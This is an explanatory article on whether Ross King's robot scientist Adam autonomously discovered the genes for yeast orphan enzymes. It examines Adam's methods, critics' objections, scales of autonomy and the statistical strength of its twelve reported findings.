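# Did the robot scientist Adam make autonomous discoveries? The debate over Ross King's claim

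## What Adam did and what King claimed for it

Adam was a laboratory robot that the computer scientist Ross King and colleagues built at Aberystwyth University in Wales to study the genes of baker's yeast. Artificial intelligence software worked out what to test, and the robot grew the yeast and measured it. In April 2009 the team reported in the journal Science that Adam had formed new hypotheses about yeast genes and confirmed a dozen of them by experiment. They believed Adam was the first machine to independently discover new scientific knowledge. Critics have questioned how much of the work people did, how new the findings were, and whether a programmed machine can discover anything, a doubt that Ada Lovelace raised about computers in the nineteenth century.

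King calls this kind of machine a robot scientist, meaning a system that forms hypotheses, designs experiments, physically carries them out, interprets the results, and repeats the cycle.

### The forerunner and the machine

King had the idea in the late 1990s, after taking up a first academic post at Aberystwyth. King, Whelan and colleagues described the first version in *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (Nature, 2004). They gave the system a logical model of one small part of yeast chemistry, the reactions that build the aromatic amino acids, and it had to work out which genes were responsible for which reactions. Biologists already knew the answers, so the test was how cheaply the system could recover them. Its strategy for choosing experiments was competitive with human performance. It cost a third as much as always picking the cheapest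 experiment, and a hundredth as much as picking at random.

The 2004 abstract already describes a machine that forms hypotheses, tests them with a robot and repeats the cycle. In a 2026 Robohub interview, *What I’ve learned from 25 years of automated science*, however, King said that the team had shown that each step could be automated individually but had not automated the whole cycle, and that the system had done no new science. Whelan and King's *Using a logical model to predict the growth of yeast* (2008) likewise describes the first system as limited to rediscovery within a single pathway. Adam was the attempt to automate the whole cycle and do new science.

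The team commissioned Adam, an automated laboratory the size of a small office cubicle, at the end of 2005. It had a freezer, liquid dispensers, incubators, a centrifuge, two plate readers to measure growth, and three robot arms to carry plates between them. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010), a review by Adam's own team, puts its capacity at up to 1,000 experiments a day, with a typical experiment running for four days. The hardware cost about £450,000, according to Aberystwyth University's *The Robot Scientist*, an account of the project's public impact. People had to prepare eight components before Adam could start, including the model of yeast chemistry and the software for analysing results, and it was wise to keep a technician nearby.

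Adam also repeated the 2004 problem, this time with the cycle automated. The results were slightly better than the original ones, according to the *Supporting Online Material* for the Science paper. This tested the automation on known biology. The claim to new knowledge is based on a separate study of yeast enzymes with no known gene.

### Genes, enzymes and orphans

A gene is a stretch of DNA that encodes a protein, meaning that it carries the instructions for making it. Many proteins are enzymes, which speed up particular chemical reactions in the cell. The small molecules that enter and leave these reactions are called metabolites. A pathway is a series of reactions in which each uses the product of the one before. Yeast uses a large network of pathways to turn food into new yeast cells.

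Biologists have studied that process for more than 150 years, but their account of it still has gaps. They have good reason to think that some enzymes, called orphan enzymes, act in yeast, but they do not know which genes encode them. Adam's task was to identify those genes.

One way to learn what a gene does is to remove it and see what changes. Adam's freezer held a complete collection of yeast deletion strains, each lacking one chosen gene. The robot could not observe genes or enzymes directly, so it measured how the yeast grew by shining light through small wells of it. Denser cultures let less light through, so repeated readings gave a growth curve, which plots the amount of yeast against time. From each curve the software extracted quantities such as the delay before growth began, the maximum growth rate and the maximum density.

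Adam was looking for small differences in how yeast grows. Biologists had already found most of the genes whose loss has an obvious effect, such as leaving yeast unable to grow without a particular nutrient. Losing one of the remaining genes changes growth only a little, and a person comparing a few growth curves by eye would probably miss many of these changes.

### One enzyme, step by step

The best-known case concerns 2-aminoadipate transaminase, an enzyme in the pathway yeast uses to make the amino acid lysine. It reversibly converts 2-oxoadipate and glutamate into 2-aminoadipate and 2-oxoglutarate. Researchers have studied the enzyme since the 1950s, partly because it is a possible target for antifungal drugs.

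Adam's reasoning began with a gap in its model of yeast metabolism. The model is a network of metabolites linked by enzymes, written as logical statements in the programming language Prolog. The software listed the orphan reactions, which had no gene assigned to them. It then identified those whose removal left no route through the network from the starting nutrients to the compounds that a growing cell needs. The reaction catalyzed by 2-aminoadipate transaminase was one of the orphans on the list.

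Next the software searched a database of genes from other organisms for any that encode the same enzyme, and found one, Aadat in the brown rat. A standard program for comparing protein sequences then found three yeast proteins that resemble the rat protein. Their genes, in order of similarity, are YER152C, YJL060W and YGL202W. (*Rise of the Robo Scientists*, King's 2011 article in *Scientific American*, prints the third as YJL202w.) Adam's hypotheses were that each of the three genes encodes 2-aminoadipate transaminase.

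The team calls this step abduction, which is inference from an observation or a gap to a hypothesis that would explain it. Sparkes and colleagues distinguish it from deduction, which derives facts from known facts and rules, and induction, which infers general rules from known facts. Abduction infers hypothetical facts. Here the observation is that a yeast protein resembles a rat protein. If the two genes descend from a common ancestor and have kept its function, that would explain the resemblance, and the yeast gene would encode the enzyme too. This hypothesis could be false, since related proteins often have different functions, so an experiment is needed to test it.

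Biologists make the same inference whenever they label the genes of a newly sequenced organism by comparing them with known genes. The 2004 system had generated its hypotheses by pure logic, but the team found that method too inefficient for a model of all of yeast metabolism, so they gave Adam an automated version of the biologists' method. The form of reasoning was therefore ordinary, and Adam's software supplied the particular pairings of gene and enzyme.

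The software used deduction to turn a hypothesis about a gene into a prediction about the cloudiness of a well. Using the hypothesis and the model, it looked for metabolites within two reactions of the orphan enzyme, then checked which of these the laboratory had in stock. For 2-aminoadipate transaminase there were three: lysine, 2-aminoadipate and saccharopine. If YER152C does encode the enzyme, yeast without that gene should have trouble at this point in the pathway, and an extra supply of a nearby metabolite should affect it differently than it affects normal yeast.

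Each test therefore needed four kinds of culture, because both strains had to grow with and without the added metabolite. The comparison was between two differences:

(deletion strain with metabolite − deletion strain without) and (normal yeast with metabolite − normal yeast without)

Comparing the growth of the deletion strain with that of normal yeast is not enough, because a strain can grow slowly for many reasons. A metabolite can also help or hinder all yeast alike. Taking the difference of differences removes both effects and leaves the part that depends on the missing gene and the metabolite together. The hypothesis predicted only that the two differences could be told apart, not by how much.

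Adam grew the cultures on plates of 96 wells, which allowed 24 repeats of each of the four combinations. Wells at the edge of a plate may be warmer or drier than those in the middle, so the software spread the combinations across the plate in a balanced pattern called a Latin square. It analysed the results with decision trees, a machine-learning method that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. The question was whether the trees could distinguish the strains by their growth measurements more accurately than they would with shuffled labels. For all three genes, the results fitted the hypothesis.

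In Scientific American, King also describes a more sophisticated way of choosing experiments. Adam's software gives each hypothesis a probability and each possible experiment a cost, then looks for the series of experiments expected to eliminate all but one hypothesis at the lowest cost. This method suits problems where only one hypothesis can be right, such as the 2004 problem. More than one of the three aminoadipate hypotheses could be right, since more than one gene can encode the same enzyme. For the orphan enzymes, the *Supporting Online Material* describes the simpler procedure above.

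When an experiment confirms or refutes a hypothesis, Adam is designed to add the result to its model of metabolism, where it can inform the next round. Across the study, Adam formed and tested 20 hypotheses about the genes for 13 orphan enzymes, and the team reported 12 of the hypotheses as new and confirmed.

### How the wording changed

The abstract of the *Science* paper, *The Automation of Science*, says that Adam "autonomously generated functional genomics hypotheses" about yeast (hypotheses about what its genes do) and tested them with laboratory automation. The researchers then confirmed its conclusions by hand. The abstract does not claim that Adam was the first machine to do anything.

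Aberystwyth University's *First science discovery for robot* (2009), the press release of 2 April, reported that the researchers believed Adam was "the first machine to have independently discovered new scientific knowledge". The University of Cambridge (2009), where some of the team worked, issued the same sentence and added a comment from Stephen Oliver, a co-author and professor of systems biology. Oliver said the novelty lay in Adam's ability to formulate hypotheses on its own and test them. He put less weight on its ability to handle large amounts of data, which other laboratory systems of the time shared.

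The team's later papers drop the qualification. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015), a paper on Adam's successor Eve, calls Adam the first machine "demonstrated to have autonomously discovered novel scientific knowledge". *Genesis* (2024), on the group's next robot, also omits "demonstrated" and calls Adam the first machine to have done this. The project's old web page, Aberystwyth University's *Robot Scientist*, makes the most cautious claim, that the robot scientist is "perhaps the first physical implementation" of scientific discovery in a microbiology laboratory.

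The most recent version of the claim is also one of the most precise. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a survey from August, calls Adam the first machine to make new discoveries "through cycles of hypothesis formation and physical experimentation". This is narrower than the claim in the press release because it allows for earlier machines that contributed new knowledge in other ways, and there had been several.

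### First at what?

Programs took part in scientific work for decades before Adam. DENDRAL, which a Stanford group developed in the 1960s, inferred the structure of molecules from mass spectra, the patterns recorded when an instrument breaks molecules into charged fragments. Its companion Meta-DENDRAL learned general rules for how molecules break up, and its rules for a group of steroids were published in 1976 as a contribution to chemistry. If "first" means the first program to add something new to the scientific record, Adam was not the first, because Meta-DENDRAL did so more than thirty years earlier.

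Other parts of Adam's cycle had precedents too. BACON, from the 1970s and 1980s, rediscovered well-known scientific laws by finding equations that fitted numerical data. KEKADA could propose hypotheses and plan experiments, but it is best known for reconstructing how Hans Krebs discovered the way the body makes urea. In 1986 Don Swanson showed how to form new hypotheses by connecting published findings that no paper had linked, and used this method to propose that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. King credits Jan Żytkow and colleagues with the first AI system to control laboratory instruments directly, in 1990.

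None of these systems both discovered something new and ran experiments to confirm it. Meta-DENDRAL produced new rules but ran no experiments, and the 2004 robot scientist experimented but found nothing new. King claims that Adam did both, forming hypotheses whose answers were not already known and then confirming them in the physical world. He writes in Scientific American that the ability to conduct physical experiments is crucial if such systems are to work even semi-independently. There is good reason to require this, because a program that only analyses data depends on people to decide what to measure next, whereas Adam could make the measurements needed to test its own hypotheses. But this is still a choice of definition, and Adam counts as the first only if every part of the definition is kept. Discover magazine, for instance, described Adam as the first machine "to both form hypotheses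 and experimentally confirm them", which leaves out the requirement that the hypotheses be new. Without that requirement, the 2004 system has a fair claim to being first.

Later reviews repeat the claim in various forms. *Automating the Practice of Science* (Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) calls Adam "the first fully automated machine to discover novel scientific knowledge". King is a co-author, so this is not an independent assessment. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* (Fox and Martens, 2026), written by researchers outside Adam's team, more specifically describes Adam as the first machine able to generate hypotheses about the genes behind yeast metabolism and then test them autonomously. That version is much easier to defend, though a first within yeast genetics is a smaller achievement than a first in the history of science. Both reviews cite the team's published results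 without retesting them, so they show how widely the claim has been accepted but add no new evidence for it.

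## How much of the work Adam did without people

King's claim depends on Adam having worked "independently" or "autonomously", and either word can cover three kinds of work. The first is the physical work of pipetting, carrying plates and measuring growth. The second is making the decisions within the experimental cycle, such as which gene to test and which metabolite to add. The third is setting the problem, which here was to find the genes that encode orphan enzymes. Adam did almost all of the physical work. Its software also made the decisions within the cycle, though it followed rules that people had written, and King's team set the problem.

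### What people prepared

In the Science paper, the team listed eight components that Adam needed before it could start on the orphan enzymes:

1. a logical model of yeast metabolism, covering about 1,200 genes and 800 metabolites
2. a general database of the genes and proteins involved in metabolism
3. software to form hypotheses about which genes encode the orphan enzymes
4. software to deduce experiments that could test those hypotheses
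5. software to plan the experiments in detail, using deletion strains and added metabolites
6. software to run the laboratory equipment and record the data
7. software to turn the measurements into growth curves and extract quantities from them
8. software to relate the results to the hypotheses, including statistics to decide which differences were significant

Some of this was other people's work. Sparkes and colleagues explain that the team based the metabolic model on an earlier one. According to the *Supporting Online Material*, most of the database came from KEGG, a public collection of data on genes and pathways, and the company Caliper Life Sciences wrote the software that controlled the laboratory equipment.

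Once these components are in place, the team wrote, "no human intellectual intervention is necessary" to carry out cycles of simple hypothesis-led experiments. In this careful wording, "intellectual" leaves room for physical help and "simple" limits the kind of research. The claim also covers only running the cycles, not building the system, which took a great deal of human thought.

Adam's reliance on human preparation does not by itself rule out autonomy, since biologists also rely on databases, instruments and methods that other people made. But a biologist who suspects that the model of metabolism is wrong can look for a better one or try a different technique. Adam could add a gene's function to its model, but it could not decide to measure something other than growth.

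The project's data catalogue, *Supporting Online Material for the paper "The Automation of Science"*, includes a list of author contributions. It divides the project into ten jobs and credits Adam with one of them, automated experimentation. It credits only people with the other nine, which include the AI software, the bioinformatics and the statistics. King conceived the idea, directed the work and drafted the paper. The list shows how much human work went into the project around the machine. It does not prove that people did by hand what Adam is supposed to have done, because the human credit for statistics may well be for writing the analysis programs.

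### Keeping Adam running

Adam's 2004 forerunner still needed people to carry plates between the liquid dispenser, the incubator and the plate reader, according to *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part I* (Coley, Eyke and Jensen, 2020), a review by chemical engineers at MIT. Adam's robot arms took over that job, and a technician only had to add supplies and remove waste from time to time. During its investigations, Adam took 6,657,024 measurements for 26,495 growth curves, about 250 per curve. King's team considered it impractical for people even to lay out such experiments on 96-well plates.

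Adam could run for a few days without help, but the team called its hardware and software "brittle" and advised having a technician nearby in case of problems. One experiment could last up to five days, so Adam could run unattended for roughly the length of a single batch.

The team also admitted that the AI programs did not yet work together seamlessly. This is a more serious weakness than a jammed robot arm, because passing results from one program to the next is part of the cycle that Adam is supposed to have automated. Neither the Science paper nor its main supporting document reports how often people stepped in during the orphan-enzyme study, or what they did. The help may have been purely clerical, such as restarting a program or moving a file, but readers cannot check this from either document. In the August 2026 survey, King recommends that the record behind every scientific claim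 should distinguish human contributions from machine ones, and such a record would show how much people did in Adam's study.

### Who chose the experiments

Adam's software could choose experiments in two ways. It could use earlier results to pick the next test, weighing probabilities against costs, or it could follow a fixed rule and try every nearby metabolite in stock. The first method is much closer to what people usually mean by a scientist deciding what to do next, so it matters which one led to the new findings.

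It was the fixed rule. The *Supporting Online Material* covers the automation of repeated cycles in a separate section, which describes the experiments on aromatic amino acids. The two graphs captioned as demonstrations of cycles, which plot accuracy against the number of rounds and against cost, also come from that problem. The data catalogue also lists the two investigations separately.

For the orphan enzymes, the team could in principle have listed every experiment on the first day. The counts in the Science paper's results table total 90 pairings of a gene with a metabolite, with one to eleven metabolites per hypothesis. The team's formal records organise this work into numbered cycles, but the supporting material gives no rule for choosing the next test based on the result of the last.

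Other accounts merge the two studies. *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* (2017) describes Adam as finding the genes for orphan enzymes in the aromatic amino acid pathway, choosing experiments to keep the total cost down. In the 2026 survey, King also writes that Adam selected experiments to discriminate among competing hypotheses and then revised their probabilities. Both descriptions fit the rediscovery study better than the one that produced new knowledge.

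Adam went from hypothesis to experiment to result 20 times, so in that sense King's statement that it made discoveries "through cycles" of hypothesis and experiment is true. The statement is doubtful if it means that Adam used one result to choose the next experiment, because the published evidence that it could do so comes from the other study, which discovered nothing new. A smarter method would have added little for an enzyme with three candidate genes and three available metabolites, where testing everything took nine plates. The fixed rule also worked without a person approving each experiment, so Adam's software still made these decisions by itself.

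### Reactions in 2009

Scientists outside the project disagreed mostly about what to call the machine. Two commented when the paper came out, in the Science Media Centre's *expert comments on the robotic discovery of original scientific knowledge*, a collection of reactions for journalists. Will Browne, a lecturer in cybernetics at the University of Reading, called Adam an important advance because it automated the choice of experiments. Robotic telescopes already worked by themselves, but scientists chose what they observed. Browne added that people still had to prescribe the subject to investigate. He was referring to software that weighs the information an experiment would give against its cost. Adam had such software, but the team demonstrated it on the aromatic amino acids.

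Duc Pham, a professor of computer-controlled manufacture at Cardiff University, thought Adam was "more like a junior lab assistant" than a scientist. He saw it as a clever combination of technologies that industry already had, robots that repeat a task without tiring, as in car factories, and computers that search large amounts of data, as supermarkets do with shopping records. The comparison suits Adam's physical work, but it suits the rest less well because junior assistants do not usually decide which genes to test.

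Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, was willing to call Adam an autonomous laboratory but was "cautious about calling it a robot scientist". He told Times Higher Education that this was because the work was not high level and the machine would always need human intelligence to function (Whittock, 2009, *Should we make way for the robots and leave the lab?*).

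The computer scientist David Waltz was more enthusiastic and considered Adam a major advance. He and Bruce Buchanan, one of the builders of DENDRAL, wrote about automating science in the same issue of Science. According to Coley and colleagues, Waltz and Buchanan described many early discovery programs as merely running calculations, without trying to close the loop between results and new experiments. By that standard Adam was a clear step forward, because it was built to close the loop in a real laboratory.

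A more fundamental objection came up in an online forum discussion of Adam and a Cornell program that found conservation laws in measurements of moving objects. One participant argued that whoever selects the relevant variables does most of the thinking. The Cornell researchers had picked heavy objects, so that air resistance hardly mattered, supplied positions and velocities instead of raw video, and told the program to look for quantities that stay constant. In the participant's view, if people give a machine 89 of the 90 bits of the right hypothesis, finding the last one is not very impressive. Another participant replied that the program had still done in a short time what would take a person years by hand.

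The critic thought the same objection applied to Adam but did not develop the argument. It largely does apply, which reduces Adam's share of the work but does not eliminate it. King's team had already decided that growth would reveal what a gene does, that adding nearby metabolites would make the effect visible, and that every answer would match a gene to an enzyme. Those were probably the harder steps. But the team had not told Adam which gene went with which enzyme, and for some of the enzymes nobody knew.

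### King's replies on "autonomously"

In Scientific American in 2011, King conceded that critics had some justification for saying that Adam resembles an assistant more than an independent scientist. The team could not set Adam up and come back several weeks later to read its conclusions. The hardware and software often broke down, and the software modules still needed some human interaction to work together. King nevertheless maintained that forming and confirming hypotheses did not depend on human intellectual or physical effort.

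The words "or physical" make King's claim stronger than the one in the 2009 Science paper, which ruled out only intellectual intervention. They are also hard to reconcile with the rest of his answer. If a technician has to load supplies and repair the machine, the process depends on some physical effort, so the 2009 claim is easier to defend.

Some critics argue that robot scientists are merely tools and that a human is always in the loop. King, Schuler Costa and colleagues replied in *Automating Science* (2018) by citing a draft standard from the engineering association IEEE. Under that standard, a robot is autonomous if it solves a given task without human intervention while adapting to its conditions. The group said that the existing robot scientists, Adam and Eve, meet this definition.

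This definition answers the charge that a machine cannot be autonomous if people gave it the task, because it assumes that they did. For the same reason, it cannot show that Adam was autonomous in choosing what to study, and the same article concedes that Adam and Eve are very far from seeking out their own scientific problems. Whether Adam met the rest of the definition is also debatable. Adam often broke down and needed a technician, so it did not always work without intervention. It was also not especially good at adapting, and King and colleagues write that human scientists remain unequalled at dealing with unexpected situations.

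### Six questions about autonomy

Coley and colleagues suggest a more detailed test, made up of seven questions. They note that there is no precise threshold between automation and autonomy, but that autonomy generally involves making decisions and adapting to unexpected outcomes. They compare a toy slot car, which sets its own speed on a fixed track, with a self-driving car in a city. Both get around successfully, but driving in a city is far harder. The questions are meant to judge where a system falls between such extremes. The last, on whether the outcome adds to broader scientific knowledge, is optional and is not really about autonomy. Coley and colleagues do not apply the questions to Adam, but the published details are enough to answer the other six.

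The team gave Adam a narrow goal, which was to match genes to orphan enzymes in one species. A broad goal in the review's sense would be to find an effective treatment for a disease, which leaves the system to work out what to measure. Adam's software chose which enzymes to work on, but the team told it to look at orphans because they considered these a good place to find something new.

Adam's search was heavily constrained. Every hypothesis had to link one yeast gene to one enzyme, and the gene had to resemble a gene for that enzyme in another organism. Every experiment had to use a deletion strain from the freezer and a metabolite from the stock list. Adam could not formulate any other kind of explanation for a change in growth, even if it was the correct one.

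Adam selected its experiments automatically. The review mentions a scale that runs from people making every decision, through computers that act once a person approves, to computers that act and then inform people if necessary. Adam was near the automatic end. But its selection rule for the orphan enzymes was simple, and the review points out that people are easier to do without when the search space is small and the experiments are cheap.

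Adam's search was much more efficient than brute force, mostly because it narrowed the candidates before any experiment. Each plate tested one gene with one metabolite, so testing all of the roughly 1,200 genes in the model with the three metabolites available for 2-aminoadipate transaminase would have taken about 3,600 plates. Comparing yeast proteins with the rat protein reduced this to nine. That comparison is a standard technique, however, and Adam's software ran all nine plates without any clever way of choosing among them.

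Adam performed its experiments almost entirely by robot. This is the strongest part of the case for its autonomy, and the area where it improved most on the 2004 system.

Adam organised and interpreted its results mostly by itself. Its software analysed the raw readings and assessed whether each result was consistent with the hypothesis. People then checked the statistics with conventional methods and the biology with their own experiments, and they worked out which of the conclusions were new.

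Adam therefore carried out the work largely on its own but had little freedom in what it did. It was more like the slot car than the self-driving car, although it could choose between some branches of the track.

The review's own passage on Adam is harsher, but it describes an earlier system. Coley and colleagues use the name Adam for the original demonstration on aromatic amino acids, in which the system chose one of 15 deletion strains and one or two of nine metabolites. They call this space of 675 possible experiments "extraordinarily narrow" and report that the system reached an accuracy of 80.1%, against 74.0% for always picking the cheapest experiment not yet done. They conclude that it was almost a closed loop, except that people still had to move the plates. The 2009 machine did not need people to do that. The criticism of narrowness still applies to it, though less strongly, because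 it worked with a model of all of yeast metabolism but could investigate only one kind of question about it.

### King's scale of autonomy

In the August 2026 survey, King sets out a scale for how much people intervene in a machine's research:

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the calculations and searches that people request | Everything else |
| 1 | One limited task, such as analysing data | Define the task and interpret the result |
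| 2 | Several linked tasks, which may include proposing hypotheses or experiments | Select, approve and pass on information repeatedly |
| 3 | Chooses and runs experiments, analyses the results and updates a model, all within a predefined question | Set the objective, the available actions and the limits |
| 4 | Runs a research programme in a broad field and forms its own subsidiary questions | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and points for review |
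| 5 | Finds important problems and invents new concepts and methods | Take no part in the discovery process |

King does not place Adam on this scale when he sets it out, so any placement is an inference. Level 3 is the closest match, because King's team set the objective, the available actions and the limits, and Adam worked within them. The match is imperfect because the software modules needed some human interaction, which is more typical of level 2. The published material on the orphan enzymes also does not show Adam using results to choose its next experiments. Level 4 is too high, since Adam could not form a new question of its own.

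Elsewhere in the survey, a table describes Adam's discovery loop as the "first fully autonomous" one led by hypotheses, and lists a narrow and highly structured domain as its main limitation. This description is consistent with level 3 only if "fully" applies to the loop and not to the research as a whole, and a reader who saw the phrase alone could easily take it to mean more. King also warns that autonomy is separate from scientific importance, since a level 3 system could make an important discovery and a level 5 system could produce trivial or incorrect work. By that reasoning, Adam's limited autonomy does not by itself make its results less of a discovery.

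Comparing Adam with more recent systems makes the human contribution to its work easier to see. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) accept that Adam produced knowledge no human had supplied, but stress that people had engineered its model of the organism, its assays, search space and hardware in advance. In their own experiment, they gave groups of general-purpose AI agents access to papers and computing tools and told them to make progress within a given scope, sometimes as wide as a whole field. They supplied no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. The agents had far more freedom than Adam to decide what to work on, but in a sixth area they could only propose laboratory experiments, whereas Adam ran its own.

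## Whether Adam's findings were new and well supported

Adam discovered new knowledge only if its findings were correct and biologists did not already know them. These are factual questions, separate from whether a program can be original, and King's team published enough data to largely answer them.

### The 20 hypotheses

People usually mention Adam's 12 discoveries, but it tested 20 hypotheses, and the other eight help to show how far the 12 can be trusted. After the experiments, the team searched databases and the scientific literature for what biologists already knew about all 20 genes. The results table in the Science paper gives this breakdown:

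| Earlier evidence about the gene | P below 0.05 | P above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| None for Adam's hypothesis | 12 | 1 (YJL045W) |
| Supports Adam's hypothesis | 5 | 1 (MEU1) |
| Suggests another explanation | 1 (BCY1) | 0 |

P is the probability of getting a result at least this strong by chance. The team used the common convention that a P below 0.05 counts as significant. The 12 new findings assign genes to seven enzymes, since several genes share an enzyme:

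| Gene | Enzyme in Adam's hypothesis | Function already on record | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOL3 | glucosamine-6-phosphate deaminase | 6-phosphogluconolactonase | below 0.0001 |
| SOL1 | glucosamine-6-phosphate deaminase | possible role in tRNA export | below 0.0001 |
| SOL4 | glucosamine-6-phosphate deaminase | 6-phosphogluconolactonase | 0.0002 |
| SFA1 | threonine 3-dehydrogenase | alcohol dehydrogenase | below 0.0001 |
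| XYL2 | threonine 3-dehydrogenase | xylitol dehydrogenase | 0.0052 |
| THI22 | pyridoxal kinase | phosphomethylpyrimidine kinase | below 0.0001 |
| YNR027W | pyridoxal kinase | bud-site selection | 0.0259 |
| YNR073C | mannitol-1-phosphate 5-dehydrogenase | putative mannitol dehydrogenase | below 0.0001 |
| GTT2 | maleylacetoacetate isomerase | glutathione S-transferase | 0.0003 |
| YJL218W | serine O-acetyltransferase | unknown | 0.0005 |
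| BNA3 | 2-aminoadipate transaminase | kynurenine aminotransferase | 0.0084 |
| YER152C | 2-aminoadipate transaminase | uncharacterized | 0.0332 |

Most of these genes already had another recorded function, in six cases based on direct experiments. The team did not treat this as contradicting Adam unless the other function could explain how the deletion strain grew. That is reasonable because one enzyme can catalyze several reactions, but people had to judge each gene separately. For SOL3 and SOL4, the *Supporting Online Material* argues that the recorded function is chemically close to the one Adam proposed, that the experiments behind the recorded function may not distinguish the two, and that yeast lacks the proteins that normally perform the function Adam proposed. These arguments make Adam's hypothesis plausible but do not confirm it.

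Adam's probable error was its hypothesis that the gene BCY1 encodes the enzyme glutaminase. The growth evidence for this hypothesis was among the strongest in the study, with all 11 metabolites affecting the deletion strain as predicted. But biologists already had good evidence that BCY1's protein helps to control other enzymes, which may be enough to explain the growth results. Adam's model included no control mechanisms, so its software could not take this explanation into account. The team left open the possibility that the protein has both functions.

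### Orphans that were not orphans

Six of the 20 hypotheses already had strong support in the literature. Adam's software treated these enzymes as orphans because its database was incomplete. According to the team's *Protocol for Hypothesis Generation by BioInformatics*, the search began with 229 reactions that had no gene in an earlier model of yeast metabolism. The team then fixed the database in October 2006. An enzyme counted as an "orphan" if the model had no gene for it, even if biologists already knew of one. The six genes correspond to five enzymes, so at least five of Adam's 13 orphans were not really orphans.

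The team took advantage of this mistake by using the six genes as a positive control, a test on cases where the right answer is known. The test was fair because Adam's software did not have those answers. The growth experiments supported five of the six hypotheses. The hypothesis about MEU1 was also right, but the evidence for it was weak (P = 0.14).

A positive control shows that a method can recognise correct hypotheses, but not how often it accepts wrong ones. To measure that, the team would have needed a negative control, such as deletion strains for genes unrelated to the enzyme. Neither the Science paper nor its main supporting document describes one. The closest thing to a negative control is BCY1, which Adam's method accepted.

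Seven of the hypotheses could therefore be checked against the literature, and Adam had got six of them right before it grew any yeast. This suggests that much of Adam's success came from comparing protein sequences. The sample is probably biased in Adam's favour, though, because biologists are more likely to publish what a gene does than what it does not do.

King gave a different count in Scientific American in 2011, writing that Adam had "experimentally confirmed 20 hypotheses", of which seven were already known, one appeared wrong and 12 were new. The 2009 table has only six known cases. If the 12 new cases and the error are the same in both accounts, the seventh known case must be YJL045W, which Adam's hypothesis linked to the enzyme L-aspartate oxidase. The team's literature table lists no earlier evidence for that function, but King may have learned of some later or simplified his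 account. Either way, the number of new findings did not change, but "confirmed" is too strong a word for all 20 hypotheses, because two missed the significance threshold.

### What the probabilities measure

Adam's software evaluated each experiment by how well decision trees could tell the two strains apart. According to the *Procedure to automatically interpret trial results for novel biology*, part of the team's published records, the software combined predictions from 100 trees that used 13 growth measurements, and tested the trees on wells left out of their training.

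For the 12 new findings, the best accuracy ranged from 73% to 97%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The software compared wells in pairs, one with the added metabolite and one without, so each well was counted many times. A standard test would therefore exaggerate the evidence, so the team calculated P by comparison with shuffled labels.

A low P therefore means that removing the gene probably changes how yeast responds to the metabolite. This doesn't show that the gene probably encodes the enzyme, because removing a gene can change that response in other ways, as may well be the case with BCY1.

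Another possible problem is that Adam tried up to 11 metabolites per gene, and the results table gives only the highest accuracy. The best of 11 results can look impressive by luck. Out of concern about "multiple hypothesis testing", the team's *Procedure to calculate the strength of evidence based on integrated trials results* calls for combining all the trials for a gene and comparing the combination with chance. The probabilities therefore appear to allow for the number of metabolites, but they do not allow for the number of hypotheses, because the team applied the 0.05 threshold to each of the 20 separately.

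King's team did not publish a correction for this, but the table contains everything needed to calculate one. If none of the 20 deletions had any effect, about one hypothesis would still pass by chance (20 × 0.05 = 1). The Bonferroni correction, a simple and strict remedy, divides the threshold by the number of tests:

0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025

Eight of the 12 new findings pass this threshold; the exceptions are XYL2, BNA3, YNR027W and YER152C. The same eight pass even if each of the 90 gene-metabolite pairs counts as a separate test, which lowers the threshold to about 0.00056. So the result would hold even if the probabilities did not fully allow for the choice of metabolite.

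Most of the growth results are therefore unlikely to be due to luck. But the correction is a poor guide to which hypotheses are true. BCY1 passes it easily, while BNA3 and YER152C fail, even though they are the only two of the 12 that the team went on to support with direct tests of the proteins.

### The "50-year-old puzzle"

Those two genes belong to Adam's best-known case, the lysine enzyme 2-aminoadipate transaminase. A comparison with a rat gene had produced three candidate genes for this enzyme. The Science paper states that the result "sheds light on, and perhaps solves, a 50-year-old puzzle". Yong (2009), in *Enter Adam, the Robot Scientist*, described the puzzle as an enzyme whose gene no one had found.

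That was not quite right, because Urrestarazu and colleagues had shown in 1998 that the protein from one of the three candidate genes, YGL202W (better known as ARO8), can carry out the reaction. The KEGG database already listed ARO8 as encoding the enzyme. The *Supporting Online Material* acknowledges that the reaction "was not an orphan", at least in KEGG. Adam's database did not link ARO8 to the enzyme.

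The real puzzle was the narrower one of which genes encode the different forms of the enzyme. Biochemists had found in the 1960s that yeast has at least two forms, and the 1998 study suggested that ARO8 might encode one of them. Adam's new contribution was to propose BNA3 (the common name of YJL060W) and YER152C. *Summary of Evidence About the Genes Encoding the Orphan Enzyme 2A2OA* concludes that these two genes encode the smaller form and ARO8 the larger one. Two BNA3 proteins joined together have about the right mass for the smaller form. ARO8 matches the larger form less well, which King's team thought might be due to a measurement error.

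To test the three genes more directly, people on the team purified the proteins the genes encode and mixed each one with 2-aminoadipate and 2-oxoglutarate. A protein with the right activity turns these into 2-oxoadipate and glutamate. A second enzyme in the mixture then breaks down the glutamate and produces NADPH, which absorbs ultraviolet light, so rising absorbance shows the reaction is happening. As controls, the team ran the test with no added protein and with the protein from SFA1, a gene Adam had linked to a different enzyme. All three candidates showed the activity, and the team reported that it was higher with 2-aminoadipate than with the amino acids alanine or aspartate.

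This test is better evidence than a growth curve because it examines the protein itself. But it shows only what the protein can do in a test tube, and yeast may not rely on that protein to make lysine. The test also ran the reaction backwards, using up 2-aminoadipate, which yeast makes on the way to lysine.

The team also deleted the genes in pairs, because one gene can hide the loss of another. Yeast lacking both ARO8 and BNA3 died. Deleting both ARO8 and YER152C had a larger effect than deleting either alone, but yeast lacking both BNA3 and YER152C grew much like yeast lacking only BNA3. The team considered these results consistent with Adam's conclusions, though the last one gives little support to the claim that YER152C encodes the enzyme. In its summary, the team rated the evidence for that gene as generally the weakest, and the *Supporting Online Material* says only that it "probably"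 encodes the enzyme. By 2011 King was writing that the experiments had confirmed Adam's conclusions about all three genes.

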